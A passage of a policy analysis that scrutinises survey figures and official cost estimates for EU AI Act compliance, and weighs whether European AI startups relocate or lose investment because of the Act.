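
Only 63 of the 113 companies answered the question about the cost of compliance. According to appliedAI, half of them expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, and about a fifth expected to pay more. ActuIA reports that six companies (9.5%) expected to pay more than €500,000. Roughly 30% are unaccounted for. Some of them may have expected lower costs or, like the four-person French startup, given no estimate.

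These answers don't confirm the Commission's estimates, because the respondents had read those estimates just before they answered. The range that appliedAI reported runs from the lowest figure on the form (€159,000) to the highest (€330,050). People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The effect is probably strong here, since many respondents knew little about the Act and had no other basis for an estimate. appliedAI could have measured it by hiding the figures from half the respondents.

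One of the form's estimates was also wrong. The form gave €193,000–330,050 for a company of 50 without a quality management system. In the source of the figures, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this is the one-off cost for a company of 100. The study's estimate for a company of 50 is €216,000–319,000, including the first year's running costs. The error is small in euros, but it means the form compared a one-off cost for one company with a full first-year cost for another.

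appliedAI published the answers under a heading that startups "do not know how to afford them". Neither this question nor any other asked whether they could. ActuIA went on to report that half the startups did not know if they could afford the effort. The closest thing to evidence is that 76 startups ticked "additional funding" in a list of support they would like, and a company can want a subsidy without being unable to pay. One German firm did describe its expected costs as "very high to existentially threatening". It develops AI to order, so it would have to assess many products, and it did not expect its customers to cover the expense. The Commission's figures, which are for a company with a single product, say little about a firm like that.

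### How the Commission's figures came about

The supporting study, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, relied mainly on Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, for the cost of a quality management system. He estimated what a company of 100 people would pay to bring one medical device to market. Six of the eleven experts who gave feedback at a workshop considered his figures the most realistic.

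To adapt them to smaller companies, the team assumed that about half of most costs were fixed and that the rest grew with the number of staff:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees / 100)

For a company without a quality management system, the fixed part is about €167,000–236,000 and the variable part about €97,000–166,000. The total is the €216,000–319,000 mentioned above for a company with 50 employees, and €171,000–242,000 for one with four. The smaller company has 92% fewer staff, but its total cost is only a fifth to a quarter lower, so it pays roughly ten times as much per employee. This supports the critics' complaint about small firms, although the split into fixed and variable costs was a rough assumption and the formula leaves out exemptions.

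The estimate is probably too high for many startups because it includes outside audits and reviews, while most providers of Annex III systems can do the check themselves. In the 100-person example, these audits and reviews make up €77,000–114,000 of a first-year total of €264,000–401,000. The total also includes an information security system, which the team expected to become good practice. But the team priced staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts thought too low for AI specialists, and left out the sales a company loses while it waits for approval.

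The European Commission's own impact assessment gave a far lower estimate of €6,000–7,000 per application. The Commission started from the CEPS team's estimate that meeting the technical requirements would cost €29,277 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop. It subtracted €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because a company has to make its product work anyway, and €7,764 for human oversight, because the customer bears that expense. It then cut the remaining €10,780 by about a third to account for things companies would do even without a law.

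The Commission also left out the cost of setting up a quality management system, reasoning that companies whose products need an outside assessment already have one. That may be true of an established medical device maker, but it is much less convincing for a young company selling recruitment software, which needed such a system under the draft even though it could assess its own product. Setting up the system may be the largest compliance expense for startups of this kind.

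The Act may add little to the certification fee for a product that already needs an outside check. The startup with the brain-pressure software told appliedAI that certification under the existing medical device rules would cost €300,000–400,000. CEPS's team estimated that assessing the AI as part of such a procedure would add €16,800, or about 5%. The startup would also have to pay to meet the Act's requirements.

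### The dispute of 2021

These calculations had caused a public argument before appliedAI's survey. It began in July 2021 with *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe*, a report by the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry US think tank. According to Tech Monitor, the Center estimated that the Act would cost EU businesses €31 billion by 2025, and more than €10 billion a year by then.

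The €31 billion matches a projection in the European Commission's supporting study, which totals €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025. The team based that projection on the assumptions that the requirements apply to every AI system in the EU and that companies do none of the work already. When the team assumed that 10% of systems were high-risk and allowed for existing practice, the total for the same years fell to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion including conformity assessments. CEPS responded in September 2021 with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*.

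Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, defended his estimate in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), saying that it accounted for the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff replied that including this cost would be misleading because most companies making AI already had such a system. Mueller has a point about individual companies, especially new ones. But the €31.3 billion projection doesn't include the cost of a quality management system, so that cost can't explain the difference between the totals.

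Mueller also said, correctly, that the debate depended on the share of systems that would be high-risk. The German MEP Axel Voss made the same point in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (March 2022). He called for a substitute assessment because he considered the definition of high-risk too broad for the 10% assumption. If the share were 25%, as in the institute's count of German startups, the €2.4 billion would rise to about €6 billion. That is a serious increase, but the total would still be only a fifth of the Center's figure.

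### The hardest duties and the actual costs

The companies found data governance and risk management the most difficult requirements, followed by accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most requirements, fewer than a quarter of respondents chose "easy". appliedAI reported that, among the provider's other obligations, the companies had the most trouble proving compliance before the first sale and maintaining it afterwards.

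CEPS's team had expected a somewhat different pattern. It estimated that human oversight, which the startups considered manageable, would take only 27 hours of staff time per system, and that training data would take a fairly high 86 hours. But it expected information for users to take the most time, at 113 hours. The team estimated costs for five requirements, and risk management, one of the two that worried startups most, was not listed separately. If the startups were right about the difficulty, the estimate may understate the cost of risk management.

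Companies can already measure what they spend on preparing, but they can measure the full cost of the high-risk duties only after these start to apply in December 2027. The appliedAI Institute for Europe still used the 2021 estimate in its 2026 study and urged the European Commission to revisit it. The Commission warned in 2025 that delays in implementing the Act could make compliance significantly more expensive, so costs may have risen since the 2021 estimate.

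## Whether startups would leave and investors withdraw

### Stopping, moving or slowing down

appliedAI does not explain why its summary gives 16% for companies that considered giving up AI or leaving the EU, while the body of its report gives about 12%. The difference may be a simple mix-up, because about 16% is also the share of startups that expected a positive effect. Or the two figures may have different denominators, the 113 companies and their 142 answers. If 18 ticks were for stopping or moving, that would be 15.9% of the companies but 12.7% of the answers.

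Both explanations are guesses, but the mix-up seems more likely. If appliedAI had switched from percentages of answers to percentages of companies in the summary, the slowdown figure should also have risen, from 51% to 64%, because 51% of 142 answers is 72, which is 64% of 113 companies. Instead it fell to 50%. However, appliedAI's heading that two thirds of startups expected a negative effect fits 16% (51 + 16 = 67) a little better than 12% (51 + 12 = 63). The difference in numbers of companies is small, since 12% of 113 is about 14 and 16% is about 18.

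Whichever figure is right, it combines two answers that the survey form listed separately: "We will stop developing AI solutions" and "We relocate our AI activities to outside the EU". A company that stops takes its product off the market, while one that relocates may go on selling it to the same European customers. Neither option contained the word "consider"; appliedAI softened the answers when it reported them. That was sensible because the law was still a draft, but it leaves unclear how firm the respondents' plans were. The relocation option also referred to AI activities, which would normally mean development work, and did not mention headquarters.

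The milder options also had problems. The survey explained "neutral impact" as meaning that the costs of compliance outweighed the benefits, which is a negative view. "Not affected" was for companies whose AI was outside the scope of the Act, but low-risk systems are inside the scope and just have no specific duties. A maker of low-risk software who expected nothing to change therefore had no accurate answer to choose.

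"Slow down" had no scale, so a week's delay and a year's delay counted the same. The question was about the respondent's own company, but appliedAI's summary presents the result as a belief that the Act will slow AI innovation in Europe. More companies expected a slowdown (51%) than were sure that their product was high-risk (33%), so at least a third of those expecting a slowdown were not sure that the strictest duties would apply to them. Some may have been thinking of the duties for general-purpose AI, or of the time they would spend finding out which duties applied to them.

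Later surveys make some slowdown plausible. According to Semafor, nearly 60% of small European technology companies told a trade group in 2025 that regulation had delayed their product development. But so did 44% of small American companies, which suggests that much of the delay has little to do with EU law. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports on a survey by the startup support organisation DutchBasecamp and a technology industry association, in which 45% of founders had paused or cancelled features and 44% had lost or delayed deals. Founders often mentioned uncertainty about AI Act duties that did not yet bind them. Both surveys asked about regulation in general, so neither measures the effect of the AI Act alone.

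### Giving up only the high-risk product

The startup with the brain-pressure software was considering dropping its medical work but keeping its AI for the creative arts, an option that was not on the survey form. Patients would then go without its medical software, as they would if the company shut down, but it would still appear in the statistics as a European AI company.

Much of the startup's burden came from existing rules on medical devices and data protection. It would have to wait around 12 months before an outside body could assess its product, and it could not afford the priority fee that would shorten the wait.

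The AI Act mainly added uncertainty. The founder could not estimate how much extra work, expertise and money compliance would take. The founder had also done degree work in explainable AI, knew that most models cannot be fully explained, and wondered what lawmakers expected. This fear may have been partly a misunderstanding. The appliedAI form named "explainability" as a subject of the requirements, but the detailed requirements it listed were only that users understand the system and receive instructions, performance figures and a description of its limits.

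The founder said the burdens were cumulative and that "we cannot stumble an entire Marathon with the AI Act on top". Working at the startup already meant earning half of what former fellow students made at large American companies, which the founder accepted because the medical work made a difference. Even a modest new burden could be decisive for such a company, but removing the Act would leave most of the existing burdens in place.

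### The investors' answers

The survey included only 15 investors, so each accounts for almost 7 percentage points, and counts are more informative than percentages. The 73% who expected the Act to make European startups less competitive matches 11 of 15. However, appliedAI's chart for that question shows 14 answers, and neither 10 of 14 (71%) nor 11 of 14 (79%) gives 73%.

Asked whether they were considering moving investments, the investors gave 19 answers, because they too could tick several boxes. The percentages that ActuIA reports fit the following counts:

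| Investors would put more money into | Share of answers | Probable count |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI startups in Europe | 42% | 8 |
| AI startups outside Europe | 36% | 7 |
| AI startups in Europe | 15.8% | 3 |

The remaining answer was presumably "other". The form had no option for leaving investments unchanged, so an investor who planned no change had to write that in or skip the question. In 11 of the 19 answers, the investor would keep the money in Europe, so the results don't show a general withdrawal.

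Nine investment firms would favour low-risk AI startups and two would favour high-risk ones, which may offer more value. appliedAI reported that every indicator it had asked about, from the likelihood of an investment to the startup's valuation, would get worse for high-risk startups. Its account of low-risk startups is contradictory, with "slightly improved access" to venture capital in the heading but a minor decline in investors' interest and more effort to win deals in the text below. Whether the Act would shift money between European AI startups or reduce the total depends on which of these is right.

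Some of the investors' caution may reflect the startups' answers, which were included in the briefing investors received. About six of the 15 investors also acknowledged that they needed to learn more about the risk categories, whose financial effect they had to estimate.

In the free-text answers, one investor reported having already acted. Their first significant investment in a high-risk European AI startup had led to a "flip", in which a new American parent company takes over the European one, and they gave regulatory risk as the only reason. Another investor advised startups to put their intellectual property into an American parent company. Others told founders not to worry and to keep building, or saw an opportunity for products that help companies comply.

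### Whether moving avoids the Act

The AI Act also binds foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a flip does not by itself free a company from it. If the brain-pressure startup moved to Boston and kept selling to German hospitals, it would have the same duties as in Germany. The startup form mentioned that foreign providers have to comply too, but only in a question about global competition that came after respondents had said whether they would relocate.

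Some companies could still have reasons to leave. A startup might give up or postpone the EU market and sell to Americans first. It might also move because its investors want it to, whether or not the move changes its legal duties. An investor who knows American company law and dislikes regulatory uncertainty may insist on a Delaware parent company even if most of the startup's customers are in Munich.

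These possibilities matter most for software that sells equally well anywhere. A company whose product depends on European hospitals, employers or public authorities would lose its customers if it left the European market, so its realistic way to avoid the high-risk duties is to drop the product.

### How many startups have moved, and why

Companies that have moved usually give markets and money as their main reasons. For the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), the consultancy EY contacted 440 companies in digital technology, biotechnology and clean technology, most of them founded in the EU and since relocated. The study counts a company as relocated if it has moved its holding company, headquarters or core operations out of the EU. EY held 91 interviews and used 71 of them. Of these 71 companies, 55 had gone to the United States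 and 13 to the United Kingdom.

The most important immediate trigger for moving was that American investors prefer, and often require, a company based in the United States. Eleven companies said investors had asked them to move, and others had moved because they expected such a request. Regulation also mattered. Founders complained about differences between member states, tax filings, compulsory notaries, labour law and data protection. Many saw the AI Act as a barrier that slowed experiments.

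The European Investment Bank acknowledges that the sample is not representative, and EY interviewed no comparison group of companies that had never thought of leaving. Timing is also a problem, because EY drew its original list from companies that had moved between 2010 and 2024. Most of the moves therefore probably came before the Act entered into force in August 2024, and some before the Commission proposed it.

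All 71 companies had moved only part of their operations. They typically hired salespeople in the United States and kept their engineers and researchers in the EU, where technical staff are good and cost less. In some cases the American company was little more than a shell to reassure investors and clients. The relocation described on appliedAI's form would be nearly the opposite, because the AI activities would leave the EU.

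Few European startups relocate, even partially. In *New evidence on startup relocation*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Domnick, Compano and colleagues (2026) found that 3.3–4.3% of European startups with venture capital had relocated, against 0.3–0.5% of comparable startups without it. Of those that moved, 97% kept some operations at home. Science|Business reports that the study covered almost 17,000 venture-backed startups and that the relocation rate ranged from 1.9% in Italy and Spain to 14.9% in Romania. The AI Act applies equally in all three countries, so it cannot explain that difference.

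Even if few startups leave, the loss can be serious. According to a summary by TUM (the Technical University of Munich), Weik, Achleitner and Braun found in an earlier study of 11,000 venture-backed startups that the 6% that had relocated across borders accounted for 17% of the value all the startups had created. They also found that foreign venture capital, especially from the United States, strongly predicted relocation.

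Surveys of intentions give much higher figures. In a 2026 survey that Amazon commissioned for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), 38% of European startups said they would consider leaving Europe to grow, as did 51% of the fastest-growing ones. According to TNW's *AWS names 12 European AI startups*, 65% said that clearer and more proportionate regulation would persuade them to stay. But in *Europe risks startup exodus* (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026), an AWS executive discussing the survey said that startups were reconsidering their location because they were not getting enough funding.

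AWS has a commercial interest in lighter rules for technology companies, and its survey was not specifically about AI startups. The Brussels Times' *Amazon study says third of Belgian startups want to leave Europe* had to be corrected on that point. IT Brief UK reports that 29% of European founders in another survey would consider moving their headquarters to the United States, and connects this with a shortage of capital.

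| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| appliedAI | Companies that might stop AI work or move it out of the EU | 12% or 16% |
| Amazon | Startups that would consider leaving Europe to grow | 38% |
| IT Brief UK | Founders who would consider moving their headquarters to the US | 29% |
| ITPro | Founders who have moved their headquarters because of regulation or are considering it | 24% |
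| TUM | Venture-backed startups that have relocated | 6% |
| Domnick and colleagues | Venture-backed startups that have relocated | 3.3–4.3% |

Far more founders consider moving than actually move, so 16% is a poor forecast of departures, especially because that figure includes companies that would stop AI work but stay where they are. This doesn't prove that the startups were exaggerating in 2022, because the Act's high-risk duties have yet to apply and the studies of actual moves mostly cover earlier years.

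A 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe gives a rough upper limit on the share of German AI startups that left the country. The institute started from a directory of 687 startups and kept 628, dropping those that had gone into liquidation, had an inactive website, had a new owner or had moved their headquarters out of Germany. The difference is 59 companies (8.6%), although the institute reports 69 (10%). It did not count the relocations separately, so the share that left Germany could be anywhere from almost nothing to a tenth, and some of those companies may have moved to another EU country.

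The Dutch software firm Bird has come closest of any company to blaming the Act for a move. In February 2025 it announced that it would move most of its operations out of the Netherlands. TNW's *Dutch unicorn Bird flees ‘overregulated’ Europe for ‘global hubs’* (2025) reports that its chief executive, Robert Vis, named the AI Act first in a list that also included financing, pay, taxes and employment law. Bird kept an office in Lithuania and, for the time being, its tax base in the Netherlands.

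Bird sells a customer messaging platform and a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Such a chatbot would normally be subject only to the AI Act's transparency duties. When Bird cut about a fifth of its worldwide workforce in 2026, mostly in Europe, Vis gave closeness to customers as the main reason, according to Brussels Signal's *Dutch unicorn Bird slashes European workforce as CEO decries burden* (2026). American customers brought in 75% of Bird's revenue. Vis said the difficulty of building a technology company in Europe was also a factor.

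### Funding for AI startups

Nobody has yet properly tested the investors' prediction that high-risk startups would find it harder to raise money. The appliedAI Institute for Europe compared German startups' funding by risk class and found no sign that high-risk startups had raised less. They had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk startups and €8.7 million for those with transparency duties. But these totals cover everything a company had raised up to July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force, so they mainly reflect what investors did before the Act was law. High-risk startups are also concentrated in fields such as health and transport, where development may cost more.

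A fairer test would compare funding rounds since 2024 for high-risk and low-risk startups of similar age in the same industry.

The institute's data show why compliance costs could worry an investor. The median startup in each class had raised only €1.4–2.4 million, although a few very well-funded companies pull the averages higher. The Commission study's estimate of €216,000–319,000 for the first year of compliance would be roughly 9–22% of that median. Even if the estimate is too high for many startups, an investor would want to know who would pay.

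Investors as a whole have kept investing in European AI. According to Startups Magazine, AI companies received 31% of all European startup funding in 2025, and AI and other deep technology together had risen from 19% of European venture capital in 2021 to 36%. In 2022, the investors appliedAI surveyed had most often said they would put more money into European startups without AI. The worldwide boom in generative AI probably outweighed whatever effect the Act had, so European AI startups might have raised even more without it.

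Europe still attracts far less AI investment than the United States. Startups Magazine reported that investment in 2025 was on course to reach $146 billion in the United States and $14 billion in Europe, a ratio of about ten to one. The shares in the foreword to appliedAI's survey give a ratio of about nine to one for 2021. The two sources define the region differently, but the gap was already about this wide before the Act became law.

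American regulation has changed as well. Fortune (2026) quotes Carl Fritjofsson, of the venture capital firm Creandum, who thought that the Trump administration had made the United States friendlier to AI, and that this had attracted more startups than its stricter immigration policy had deterred. His view supports the critics' argument that rules affect where companies go, but it also means that Europe could lose startups to American deregulation even without the AI Act.
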